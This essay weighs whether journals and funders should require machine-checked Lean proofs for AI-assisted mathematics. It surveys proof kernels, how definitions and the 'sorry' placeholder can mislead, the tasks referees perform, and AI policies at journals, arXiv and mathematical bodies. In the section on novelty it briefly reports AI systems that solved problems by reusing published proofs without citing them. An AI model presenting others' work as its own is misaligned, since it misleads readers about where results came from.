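# Should journals and funders require machine-checked proofs for AI-assisted mathematics?

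## Proof checkers, referees and the argument for a requirement

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement follows from things mathematicians already accept. When someone submits a new proof to a journal, the editor normally sends it to a referee, an expert who reads the paper and advises whether to publish it. A computer can do part of this work if the author writes the proof in a formal language. A program can then check every step, and a proof that passes is called a machine-checked proof.

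AI systems now produce mathematical papers faster than referees can read them (OpenAI published 722 AI-generated manuscripts on 6 October 2026). Some mathematicians therefore want such work accepted only with a machine-checked proof. Such a rule is called a formalization requirement, whether a journal or a funder adopts it.

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University and a journal editor, proposes an unusually explicit norm in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*. She argues that mathematicians should not count AI-generated text as a proof unless it comes with a formal version of all its definitions, theorems and proofs. A proof checker must have accepted the formal version, and human referees must have vetted both it and the ordinary text. Riehl's norm therefore adds a machine check while keeping human referees.

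### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks, step by step, definitions, statements and proofs that people write in a formal language. The one mathematicians use most is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Introduction*. Here is a small Lean theorem, adapted from the tutorial chapter *Quantifiers and Equality* in Theorem Proving in Lean 4. The first line is a definition and the other three are the theorem.

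```
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) : IsEven (a + b) :=
  match ha, hb with
  | ⟨j, hj⟩, ⟨k, hk⟩ => ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

A natural number n is even, by the definition, if n = 2k for some k. The line that begins with `theorem`, up to the sign `:=`, is the formal statement that for any natural numbers a and b, if a and b are even, then a + b is even. Everything after `:=` is the proof. Since a and b are even, a = 2j and b = 2k for some j and k. The proof then uses j + k as the number whose double is a + b. The part in square brackets does the algebra by replacing a with 2j and b with 2k, then applying the distributive law, which is called `Nat.mul_add` in Lean.

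`rw` is a tactic, a small program that builds a piece of proof. Tactics can be complicated and have bugs, but Lean's reliability does not depend on them. Lean translates whatever they build into a much simpler language, and a small program called the kernel checks the translation. In that language a statement is a type, a proof is an object, and checking the proof means checking that the object has the right type. *What is the kernel?* traces this design to the de Bruijn criterion, the principle that the search for a proof can be arbitrarily complicated as long as a small checker checks the result. Rocq, another proof assistant, follows the same principle.

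A small kernel is easier to get right. It is also small enough that outsiders can write an independent checker and use it to re-check proofs the main kernel has accepted. This is useful because kernels have had soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a false statement.

The kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps or from axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. One treats two statements that imply each other as equal, another picks an element from any collection known to be non-empty, and the third governs the construction in which mathematicians declare related objects to be the same. An author can also declare new axioms, and Lean cannot tell whether they are consistent with the others. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* includes a two-line example that declares a falsehood as an axiom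 and then proves from it that 2 = 5. Lean can, however, list every axiom a theorem depends on, including those that enter through other theorems.

That list also reveals unfinished work. An author who has not yet proved a step can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean will continue with a warning. But `sorry` uses a special axiom from which, according to Lean's documentation, one can prove anything. The gap may be in an earlier result, and The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says that Lean's editor still shows its double check marks beside a theorem that uses such a result. Because a proof can compile with these gaps, a careful reader also asks for the list of axioms.

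The example used the distributive law without proving it, because Lean's library already contains a proof. Research mathematics relies on far more existing material, most of which comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, puts Mathlib at over two million lines, covering most undergraduate mathematics, a good deal of graduate mathematics and some research topics. A library supplies both theorems and definitions, and the kernel, bugs aside, protects users against false theorems but not against wrong definitions.

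If only the 2 in the first line of the even-number example is changed to a 3, Lean accepts the theorem with the same proof. There is then a machine-checked proof that the sum of two "even" numbers is "even", where `IsEven` means divisible by three. Lean has proved nothing false, because the name `IsEven` plays no part in the check. Human experts review Mathlib's definitions for this reason, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, treats Mathlib as trustworthy because of that review. When a paper needs a concept that Mathlib lacks, its author has to supply the definition and someone has to read it.

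Acceptance therefore certifies that a specific formal statement, under specific definitions, follows from specific axioms. Statement fidelity, meaning whether the formal statement and its definitions match what the paper claims in words, is a separate matter. One way to check it is to have a trusted person write a challenge file in advance, which contains the formal statement and leaves the proof blank. A comparison tool can then confirm that a submitted proof establishes that exact statement. The tool cannot correct for a mistake in the challenge file, and The Lean Language Reference lists human error there among the remaining risks.

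Formalization means writing a statement and its proof in a proof assistant's language. Until recently people did this slowly, by hand. When AI systems do it, it is called autoformalization. Taylor distinguishes this from "semi-autoformalization", in which a human guides the definitions and statements and the AI system writes the rest. That division of labour looks sensible, because so much depends on the definitions.

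### What a referee is asked to judge

A referee's report covers much more than whether the steps of a proof follow. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026) separates five functions that refereeing has traditionally combined and asks which of them a proof checker's kernel can take over. Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist who works on mathematics from outside the profession, and the essay is unrefereed, but the list is good.

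| Function | The question for the referee | Does a kernel perform it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | Does the argument have gaps? | Yes, completely |
| Fidelity | Do the theorems mean what the introduction claims? | In part: it certifies that some exact statement holds |
| Significance | Is the result new, and does it matter? | No |
| Understanding | Can other mathematicians follow the paper and use it? | No |
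| Credit | Who should get the jobs, grants and prizes? | No |

A kernel is better than a referee at checking correctness because it rejects any proof with a gap or an error, however small. Published proofs leave out many steps, so a referee has to judge whether a paper gives enough detail to count as a proof. Lance Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), describes this judgement as subjective and says a referee will usually accept a proof with small, fixable errors.

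But Fukui's "completely" needs a qualification, because the kernel checks the formal proof, which can differ from the argument in the paper that the referee was asked about. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of autoformalization. In one, the formal statement is already fixed and correct, and an AI system has to turn a written proof into any proof that Lean accepts. In the other, it has to translate the whole text, including its definitions and arguments, without changing the meaning. Success at the first, easier task shows that the theorem is true but not that the written proof is right, because the AI system may have repaired a faulty step or found a different proof. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to cite the theorem, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to learn the method from the paper, which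 may be one reason to have human referees vet the paired text, as Riehl's norm would.

Significance includes novelty, which is a particular problem for AI-generated work. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes results from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems. In several cases, a system solved its problem by translating a proof from the existing literature, notation included, without citing it. A kernel would accept all of these proofs, and it would also accept a proof that nobody can follow. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis passed its checks in November 2026, before anyone had written out the argument for human readers.

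On credit, Fukui values the fact that a kernel accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it. But Fukui concedes that people still choose whose files to check and whose work to build on.

A formalization requirement would thus relieve referees of one of their five jobs and part of another. How much this helps depends on how much time they spend checking correctness and whether they do it well.

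### The argument in six premises

Spelled out, the case for requiring machine-checked proofs of AI-assisted mathematics runs as follows.

1. Editors and funders can pick out AI-assisted papers as a class.
2. Referees cannot check these papers reliably at the rate they arrive.
3. Someone can confirm that a formal statement says what the paper claims.
4. Editors and funders can trust the checker with AI-written code.
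5. The cost of formalization is bearable and falls on the right people.
6. Certified correctness is what publication or funding should demand.

If all six hold, journals and funders have good reason to adopt a formalization requirement. Each can fail even if the others hold, so the sections below examine them one at a time, after reviewing journals' and funders' current rules.

Riehl singles out AI-assisted papers because human mathematicians are careful about claiming to have a proof, whereas the output of the best AI systems looks good whether or not it is right. That seems a fair reason, but the requirement would still need to define which papers it covers. When members of the Lean community discussed the norm in November 2025 (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Timothy Chow asked whether decades of older computer-assisted proofs would now stop being proofs. He also brought up Shalosh B. Ekhad,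 the computer that the mathematician Doron Zeilberger credits as a co-author. Alex Meiburg replied that the norm covers only artificially generated *text*, so a calculation in a program such as Mathematica could still be part of a proof. This does not settle Ekhad's case, because its output often includes mathematical text.

On Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete*, Riehl also considered a narrower target, AI proofs that are beyond human understanding and come only in ordinary language. Riehl said there is an argument for throwing them "in the garbage" and asking for a formalized proof instead. A rule along those lines would not apply to an AI-assisted paper that an expert can follow.

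The case for any new rule depends on the claim about referees. In October 2026, the blog Proofs and Prompts began a series on publishing with the observation that AI makes papers easy to produce while refereeing remains laborious. That observation can also lead to milder remedies. In the same series, Kretschmer's *On AI Disclosures* (2026) calls on journals and conferences to require authors to state in detail which AI tools they used and for what. Some of Riehl's evidence against relying on referees concerns human work. For example, Riehl cites the late Vladimir Voevodsky's remark that hardly anyone checks a technical argument in detail when its author is trusted. If that is the problem, machine-checked proofs should be required of everyone. An AI-only rule needs evidence that AI-assisted papers are harder to referee, more often wrong, or too numerous.

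The value of a certificate depends on whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim and whether the checker is reliable. A person has to compare the statement with the claim for every paper, which Buzzard's post on Xena describes as usually, but not always, easy for someone who knows Lean. Improvements to the checker are shared, since a better kernel or another independent checker helps everyone who uses Lean. AI-written code calls for stricter checking. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones, and recommends the challenge-file comparison for any proof that might belong there.

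Formalizing papers has quickly become easier. Taylor found autoformalizing a paper far from trivial in February 2026 and much easier by November, and estimates that about ten hours of Lean classes were enough preparation for checking that an AI system had formalized one's own papers correctly. Those papers belong to a field whose members have been building their own Lean library, and the method needs a subscription to a leading AI model. An author in a field without a library would have more work to do. It also matters who does the work. If authors produce the formalizations but a handful of Lean experts must read all the formal statements, papers will wait for those experts instead of for referees.

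Certified correctness as the standard for publication or funding can mean two things, and much of the disagreement depends on which one people have in mind. In the modest version, which includes Riehl's norm, a paper needs a machine-checked proof to proceed, but referees still judge everything else. In the ambitious version, the proof is also sufficient, so any correct new theorem qualifies for publication or funding. Terence Tao rejects the ambitious version. In a lecture text quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), he argues that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if it has been formally verified.

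DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, go further and argue that a theorem becomes credible only after mathematicians have read it, criticized it and absorbed it into their work, a process that requires scarce human attention. This is a strong objection to treating a certificate as enough. It is a weaker objection to treating one as a first step, since a certified paper can still go through that process, although a large number of correct papers would use up attention too. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), reports believing results verified in Lean, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority and does not claim to *know* a result before having studied it.

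Someone who thinks every published theorem needs a complete check may still doubt that a kernel has to do it. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a proposal for AI-assisted research in information theory, grades verification from A-0 (none) to A-3 (formal verification), with checks by the authors and by independent experts in between. It would normally require a complete check of a claimed theorem, but would accept any grade above A-0. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) similarly suggests formal verification "when appropriate", alongside alternatives such as human descriptions of the central arguments and outside review before submission. To argue from these positions for a formalization requirement, its supporters have to show that the human alternatives are failing, so their case depends heavily on the claim about referees.

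## What journals, arXiv and funders ask for now

At the end of 2026, no general mathematics journal or public funder is known to require machine-checked proofs of AI-assisted work, though it would be easy to miss a new rule at a single journal. Journals mostly ask authors to disclose which AI tools they used and to take responsibility for the result. Two specialist journals that publish formalizations do expect formal proofs. Several groups of mathematicians have recommended formalization, but none of them can enforce it.

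### The Annals of Mathematics and the Kepler conjecture

Journals received proofs that referees could not fully check long before AI systems wrote any. The best-known case is the Kepler conjecture of 1611. It states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of it. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, part of it joint work with a graduate student, Samuel Ferguson. The proof reduces the problem to several thousand possible arrangements of neighbouring spheres, which computer programs then eliminate. It came to roughly 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

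The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to the paper. In 2003 the head of the panel reported that the referees were "99% certain" the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal still published a version of the paper in 2005.

The *Annals of Mathematics* rule on such papers grew out of that experience. In an undated *Statement by the Editors on Computer-Assisted Proofs*, the editors agree to consider computer-assisted proofs of "exceptionally important" theorems. Referees check the human part of the proof, which reduces the problem to one a computer can handle, as they would a traditional proof. They need not check the computer part line by line, but they look at how the authors guarded against errors. For example, the authors might have written code that an interested reader can follow, repeated the calculations, or used interval arithmetic,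 which calculates with ranges that are certain to contain the true value despite rounding. The journal prints the human part and keeps the code, documentation and output on its website.

Hales wanted more than 99% certainty. In 2003 he began the Flyspeck project to formalize the whole proof, and he and his collaborators finished it in August 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. If the *Annals* had insisted on a machine-checked proof, the paper would have appeared at least nine years later. That delay helps explain why the editors settled for less, but it is a poor argument against a requirement today because formalization is far quicker now.

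The Annals of Mathematics rule fits AI-written proofs badly because it assumes that people wrote the argument and a computer did the calculations. When an AI system writes an ordinary proof in words, there may be no code to inspect and no calculation to repeat, so the editors' safeguards would not apply. The editors would presumably send the whole text to referees as if people had written it. A Lean proof doesn't match the rule's assumption either, but the difference is helpful, because a program has checked every step of the computer part. Such a proof would probably satisfy the editors' concern about programming errors, but they do not mention formal proofs in their statement.

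### Disclosure and responsibility

Under the American Mathematical Society (AMS) policy *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Authors who use an AI tool must disclose which one they used and how, and they are responsible for the entire manuscript, including the parts the tool produced. The AMS took this rule from a February 2023 statement by the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises scholarly publishers.

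That wording suits laboratory science better than mathematics. It covers using AI to write a manuscript, produce images, and collect and analyse data. Authors are asked to disclose such use in the Materials and Methods section or a similar one, which few mathematics papers have. More importantly, it does not cover finding a proof. On a literal reading, an author who got a proof from an AI system and then wrote the paper unaided would have nothing to declare.

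The London Mathematical Society has an AI policy that mathematicians evidently wrote for their own subject. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), last updated that November, requires authors to declare uses such as generating ideas, performing calculations, constructing or verifying proofs, and improving the language. Authors must name the tool and describe what it contributed, and an editor can ask for more detail. They must also declare ordinary mathematical software if it did a substantial part of the work. The editor and the society decide whether a particular use was acceptable.

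The LMS also makes authors responsible for checking that an article is accurate before they submit it, and says this is especially important when they have used generative AI. It does not specify how they should check, so a Lean proof would meet the obligation, and so would a careful reading by the author.

The LMS allows referees and editors to use AI only to polish the wording of a report they have already written. Uploading a manuscript to an AI tool for review, in any format, is misconduct. A referee who distrusts a proof therefore cannot give the paper to an AI system and ask for a Lean version, though the LMS may not have intended this. If an LMS journal wanted machine-checked proofs, authors would have to supply them unless someone at the journal was willing to formalize papers by hand. Running an author's finished Lean file through a kernel should be acceptable, since the kernel is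 ordinary software.

The big commercial publishers seem to take much the same approach. Balospe's *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship (2025–2026)*, an anonymous factsheet and so a fairly weak source, lists disclosure rules at Elsevier and Springer Nature. Elsevier asks for a separate declaration above the references, while Springer Nature asks for the information in the Methods section or an alternative to it. Both exempt light help, which covers spelling and grammar tools and reference managers at Elsevier, and AI-assisted copy-editing at Springer Nature.

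In August 2025 COPE added undisclosed AI involvement to its grounds for retraction, which also include fraud and identity theft, according to Nair, who writes for the publishing-services company Enago. But COPE only advises journals, and an editor can act only after finding out that the author used AI.

Some evidence suggests that disclosure rules do little without enforcement. SODA, a leading algorithms conference, required AI disclosures for its 2027 meeting. Kretschmer, who served on the programme committee, judged the rule so vague that it was effectively useless. Authors who broke it wasted a lot of reviewers' time and rarely faced discipline. Only a few well-intentioned authors gave enough detail to be helpful. One group of authors admitted in their reply to reviewers that they had never read their submission, which language models had written in full. They had submitted it to test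 whether it would get past human referees.

This is one person's account of one conference, and mathematics journals may do better because they give referees more time. Compliance is also hard to measure from outside, though De Bie (2026) began to do so in *On AI statements in mathematics papers* by reading a week of new submissions in two arXiv categories. Kretschmer wants more detailed disclosure, which would probably help editors decide how suspicious to be, but even with perfect disclosure they would still have to find out whether the proof is right.

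### Two journals that expect formal proofs

The *Annals of Formalized Mathematics* (AFM) comes closest to requiring formalization. In its *Aims and scope*, the editors expect papers to come with formal proof artifacts, meaning files that a proof assistant can check. Mathematical insight gained with AI tools is out of scope without an accompanying formal proof.

The AFM editors require more than a formal proof, though. A paper has to contain new mathematics or new insight into the theory or use of proof assistants. They will not consider a paper that merely describes the formalization of a known result, whether people or an AI system did the work. The journal therefore essentially applies the modest version of a formalization requirement.

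It also expects authors to link informal statements to formal ones and explain any mismatches. This is meant to make it easier to compare the two, a task the editors call "proof auditing" and regard as difficult and inherently human. Other journals could apply the same rule to authors who choose to submit a formal proof, without requiring one from everyone.

Reviewers for AFM also consider how useful the formal code will be to others. They can ask, for example, whether it builds on existing libraries, whether its authors have documented it, and how widely the results apply. The editors stress that a paper can fall short on some of these criteria. A requirement for formalization alone would not cover usefulness, because a kernel will accept a proof built on hundreds of one-off definitions that nobody else can use.

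The other specialist journal, *Formalized Mathematics*, publishes articles written for Mizar, a proof assistant much older than Lean. Its AI policy resembles those of the general publishers. Only humans can be authors, and they are responsible for the originality, validity and integrity of their entries, even though Mizar has checked the proofs.

It is hard to say how much these two journals show about whether a wider requirement would be practical. Their authors set out to formalize something, and their referees can read the result. A general journal with the same rule would impose it on many authors who have never used a proof assistant, and would need to find referees with experience of one.

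### arXiv's one-year ban

Mathematicians usually post a paper on arXiv, a public server for research papers, before a journal has refereed it. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output, 404 Media reported. These authors lose the right to post for a year, and after that a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before they can post them.

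Dietterich gave two kinds of example. One is a reference to a nonexistent paper. The other is a remark from the model to its user that the authors forgot to delete, such as an offer to revise a summary further or a note to replace the numbers in a table with real ones from their experiment.

Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later gave CERN Courier (2026) more detail. A detection algorithm looks for suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about any it misses. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year. The peer-review condition is less strict than Dietterich's announcement suggested, because arXiv imposes it only "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts it after three peer-reviewed submissions. All co-authors normally share responsibility if they agreed to be listed. CERN Courier describes the penalty as a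 way of enforcing arXiv's existing standards, not as a new rule.

This penalty is one of the few responses to AI-generated papers with real consequences for authors, but it does little to address whether proofs are correct. Dietterich said that authors are responsible for errors in AI output they include. However, an ordinary mathematical error is not incontrovertible evidence that nobody checked the paper, since careful mathematicians also publish false lemmas. A paper with a false proof would escape the penalty if its references were genuine and it contained no leftover remarks from the model. A paper with a correct, machine-checked theorem could in principle get its authors banned because of an invented reference.

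That limit is reasonable because arXiv's stated mission is to share research quickly and freely, and it has never claimed to referee papers. It would also struggle to do more. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026, a record. In the same article, Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can apply even the existing penalty consistently. Richardson cites an estimate that thousands of manuscripts with invented references will appear on arXiv each year, and notes that staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals.

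If arXiv required formalization, a proof-checking kernel could handle the volume much better than moderators can. Someone would still have to compare each formal statement with its paper, though, and arXiv relies on moderators who are already under strain.

### What groups of mathematicians recommend

The most widely endorsed text on the subject is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a working group published on 2 June 2026 after a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. More than 4,400 people have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union, which represents national mathematical societies, has endorsed it.

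The Leiden Declaration recommends that mathematical organizations and non-profit funders hold automated results to standards that address the particular risks of automation. Such standards "might include" formal verification "when appropriate", among other things. The declaration separately asks individual mathematicians to provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate", to make reviewing easier for their colleagues. Neither recommendation explains when formalization is appropriate, so an organization that endorses the declaration commits itself to very little on this point.

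The vagueness may be deliberate. The endorsers include the Mathlib Initiative and the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, which both exist to promote formal mathematics. In its announcement, the institute calls the recommendations "intentionally modest". The working group also had a substantive reason for caution. It warns that AI-generated formalizations can mislead in much the same way as AI-generated prose, because the formal text may not mean what people take it to mean.

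The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) made a more specific recommendation in September. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September 2026, announced that the company was working with this group, which it described as independent. OpenAI wanted advice on how to tell mathematicians about results from a new internal model, which had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received over 600 replies.

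AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) followed on 29 September. It applies to any AI company whose models are likely to have a significant effect on mathematics. Its recommendations depend on whether anybody understands the paper. If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, the usual norms apply, and the mathematician posts a preprint, submits the paper to a journal and gives talks. AGMAI does not ask for a formal proof in this case.

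If nobody understands the paper yet, the company should formalize the proof "as far as possible". AGMAI wants the files to meet the Lean community's standards, which include supplying a challenge file. It would also like data linking each part of the written paper to its formal counterpart. If formalization would cause unacceptable delay, the company should state clearly how much it has formalized, for instance everything except some standard results that experts already accept.

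Besides formalization, AGMAI asks companies to search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, rewrite the proofs in the style of a normal paper, publish the prompts and estimated computing cost, and report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve. It then asks them to help pay for the work of understanding the results. The group says it would prefer that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

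OpenAI's October release came one week later. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with Lean material. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) adds that the documentation described entries as being at different stages of review and cautioned that results without a Lean proof might still contain errors. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because an argument in one used +1 where the paper's own conventions called for −1, and the other two depended on that argument.

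It is difficult to judge whether OpenAI followed AGMAI's advice to formalize "as far as possible", because the phrase lets the company decide what was possible. A company that formalizes 42% of its results and labels the rest honestly could claim to have complied. To make this a requirement, a journal would have to replace the phrase with something an editor could check.

Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard later in October to discuss how research should change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that formal proof should "supplement" existing practice and that subject experts should guide the construction of formal libraries. The group also held that authors should understand their papers in detail and take responsibility for the claims, and that neither formal nor AI checking replaces that responsibility.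 The summit did not discuss publication separately and left it for a possible future meeting. On hiring, the participants want departments to give credit for formalization and for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. This may still matter for any later requirement, because few people will do either job for long if it harms their careers.

### Funders and prizes

Funders have so far paid for formalization tools without requiring grantees to use them. The AI for Math Fund, run by the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy with the trading firm XTX Markets, chose 29 projects in its first round, according to MIT News. In *The State of Lean* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, puts the round at $18 million and counts 14 projects that feature Lean. He also lists a $10 million gift from Alex Gerko, the founder of XTX Markets, split equally between the Mathlib Initiative and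 work to make Lean easier to use.

Public money has gone to similar work. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds the Carnegie Mellon institute that endorsed the Leiden Declaration. In October 2025, the institute and a partner in Berkeley held a week-long workshop for mathematicians to write the theory of partial differential equations in Lean (Roberts, 2026, *The NSF Mathematics Institutes*). DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has a programme called expMath for AI systems that break problems into smaller lemmas and translate between ordinary and formal mathematics.

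The AI rules that public funders have issued cover grant applications. The NSF, the European Research Council and UK Research and Innovation published guidance in 2023 and 2024 on how people may use generative AI when writing or assessing applications. The guidance concerns honesty and confidentiality, and does not cover how grantees should establish theorems.

The largest new programme aimed directly at the large volume of AI-generated mathematics is a private $15 million effort by the Simons Foundation (2026), in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic. The foundation announced it on 15 October 2026 to help mathematicians navigate the rise of AI. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented OpenAI's $5 million contribution as a response to mathematicians' anger. Anthropic is also contributing $5 million, according to 凤凰网, partly in money and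 partly in computing power and access to its Claude models.

The foundation will choose among proposals for workshops, conferences and other activities. According to EconoTimes, these should help mathematicians judge results obtained with AI, compare opinions about using it and work out how to review such results. Nothing in these accounts suggests that grantees must formalize their work, though a workshop on reviewing standards might well still propose a formalization requirement, or reject one.

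Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, finds it awkward that the two companies supplying the AI tools are also helping to pay for the standards meant to govern them. This seems a fair concern, though it would be more serious if the companies picked the recipients themselves. AGMAI had recommended that existing non-profits with established procedures distribute such money. But the companies can decide whether to keep paying, and mathematicians who depend on their tools and computing power may hesitate to propose rules that would make those tools less attractive.

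Prizes could in principle demand more than grants, because they reward finished results. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of its Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Navier–Stokes problem. Its rules, revised in 2018, require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years after it, and general acceptance by mathematicians. They do not require formal verification. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem could not win before late 2028, even if a kernel checked it immediately. The institute relies on the slow process of reading and discussion that DeMillo and Lipton consider essential, and a machine-checked proof would help only by making mathematicians more willing to accept the result.

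### The rules compared

| Rule or recommendation | Date | Whom it covers | Consequence of ignoring it | Machine-checked proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annals of Mathematics | Undated; followed the Kepler refereeing | Authors of computer-assisted proofs | The editors can decline the paper | Unmentioned |
| AMS | COPE text of February 2023 | Authors who use AI tools | Liability for a breach of publication ethics | Unmentioned |
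| LMS | November 2025 | Authors, referees and editors | The editor can reject a use of AI; uploading a manuscript for review is misconduct | Unmentioned |
| AFM | Undated | All authors | The paper is out of scope | Expected, but not sufficient |
| arXiv | May 2026 | Everyone who posts a paper | One-year ban, sometimes followed by a peer-review condition | Unmentioned |
| Leiden Declaration | 2 June 2026 | Mathematicians, organizations, funders, policymakers and AI companies | None | Encouraged "when appropriate" |
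| AGMAI | 29 September 2026 | AI companies that release proofs nobody yet understands | None | Encouraged "as far as possible" |
| Harvard CMSA | October 2026 | Mainly mathematicians, departments and funders | None | Encouraged as a supplement |
| Simons Foundation programme | 15 October 2026 | Applicants for its grants | Not applicable | No known condition |
| Clay Mathematics Institute | 2018 | Claimants of a Millennium Prize | No prize | Unmentioned |

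AFM's rules are the only ones with consequences for authors that cover formal proof. Other texts encourage it, but authors face no consequences for ignoring them. Nobody outside the specialist journals has yet required formalization, so there is no record of how authors would respond or how many papers such a requirement would block.

Journals' existing disclosure rules define AI use much too broadly for a declaration to trigger a demand for a Lean proof. The LMS rule requires authors to declare that they used an AI tool to improve their English, and few people would want to make them formalize the paper for that. Tying the demand to disclosure would also give authors a strong new reason not to declare AI use. AGMAI's test, whether any mathematician fully understands the paper, would cover far fewer papers, but an editor would usually have to take the author's word for it.

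## Which papers would count as AI-assisted

A journal that required machine-checked proofs only for AI-assisted papers would have to decide how much assistance counts and find out which papers had it. Both are difficult, because mathematicians use AI systems for many different tasks and editors mostly know only what authors tell them.

### Degrees of assistance

Craven (2026), in *Where will all the papers go?*, describes a mathematician who already knows roughly how a proof should go. She asks a language model whether anyone has published the result and whether the general shape of her argument looks right. For one lemma, the model finds a very similar result in a 1990s paper that is easy to adapt. It writes a short program that finds a counterexample to a step she had hoped to prove, saving her weeks. It also speeds up her own program, which had been too slow to finish the last part of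 the proof. Craven considers this benign because the strategy and every line of the proof are human, and the work took half as long. He contrasts it with the respectable 20-page papers on minor problems that he can now get at the press of a button.

There are several degrees of assistance between these two cases. The important difference for a rule about correctness is whether a mistake by the AI system could make the published theorem false.

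| What the AI system does | Could its mistake make the theorem false? |
| --- | --- |
| Searches the literature | Only if the authors rely on a result it misreported |
| Checks examples | Not if the authors still prove the general claim |
| Proposes a lemma or a strategy | Not if the authors prove every step themselves |
| Writes a proof of a lemma or of the whole theorem | Yes, unless a reader catches it |
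| Chooses a problem and solves it without human steering | Yes, and possibly nobody has read the proof |

*The Agentic Researcher* (2026) proposes a five-level scale, from no AI to fully autonomous research, and notes that a researcher might use different levels for different tasks in the same project. A rule would presumably have to classify a paper by its most extensive use of AI. OpenAI's October release is close to the autonomous end of the scale. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that an internal model attempted about 4,000 problems before producing the manuscripts, which have no human authors.

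Most cases are less clear. A community wiki tracks AI contributions to the problems posed by Paul Erdős, and its editors label the human involvement in each result "significant" or "non-significant". *From Solvers to Research* (2026), using counts from the wiki, reports about twice as many collaborations with significant human involvement as standalone AI results. A journal editor would have to make the same judgement about human involvement, usually with less information.

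A rule that covered any use of AI for the mathematics would make Craven's mathematician formalize her paper because a language model had found her a reference, which seems excessive. A narrower rule could cover only papers in which an AI system wrote part of the argument. This fits the purpose of a formalization requirement better, but it might not exempt her. Her theorem depends on the program that the model rewrote, and a bug introduced in the rewrite could make the theorem false even though she wrote every line of the proof.

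Small contributions are also hard to exempt. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, sees no good reason to let a machine prove Lemma 3.2 but forbid it to prove Theorem A. He is discussing what mathematicians may use AI for, but the point applies to formalization too. If Theorem A depends on Lemma 3.2, an error in the proof of either leaves Theorem A unproved.

*The Disclosure Tax* (2026), from Washington University in St. Louis, suggests a different line, which separates typesetting, literature searches and checking computations from help with the proof strategy. That line is sensible for deciding credit but works less well for correctness, because an AI-suggested strategy does no harm if a person then proves every step, whereas an AI-written proof of a dull lemma needs checking even though it barely affects credit.

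### What authors disclose

De Bie wanted to learn how many mathematicians already use generative AI in their research and how they report it. From Monday 14 to Friday 18 September 2026, he opened every new arXiv submission in two categories he follows, classical analysis and representation theory, including papers cross-listed from other categories. He recorded any statement about AI and wrote individually to the authors to request a statement or suggest improvements to an existing one. The sample was 152 papers by about 300 authors.

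| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No statement | 85 | 55.9% |
| Authors used AI for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| Authors used AI only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| Authors used no AI | 6 | 3.9% |

The two fields hardly differed. De Bie thinks the true share with mathematical use is probably above a third. If the statements are accurate, it could be anywhere from 35% (if none of the 85 papers without a statement involved such use) to 91% (if all of them did). His category for mathematical use also covers everything from exploring ideas to proving theorems, so a journal cannot learn from the survey how many papers contain an AI-written proof.

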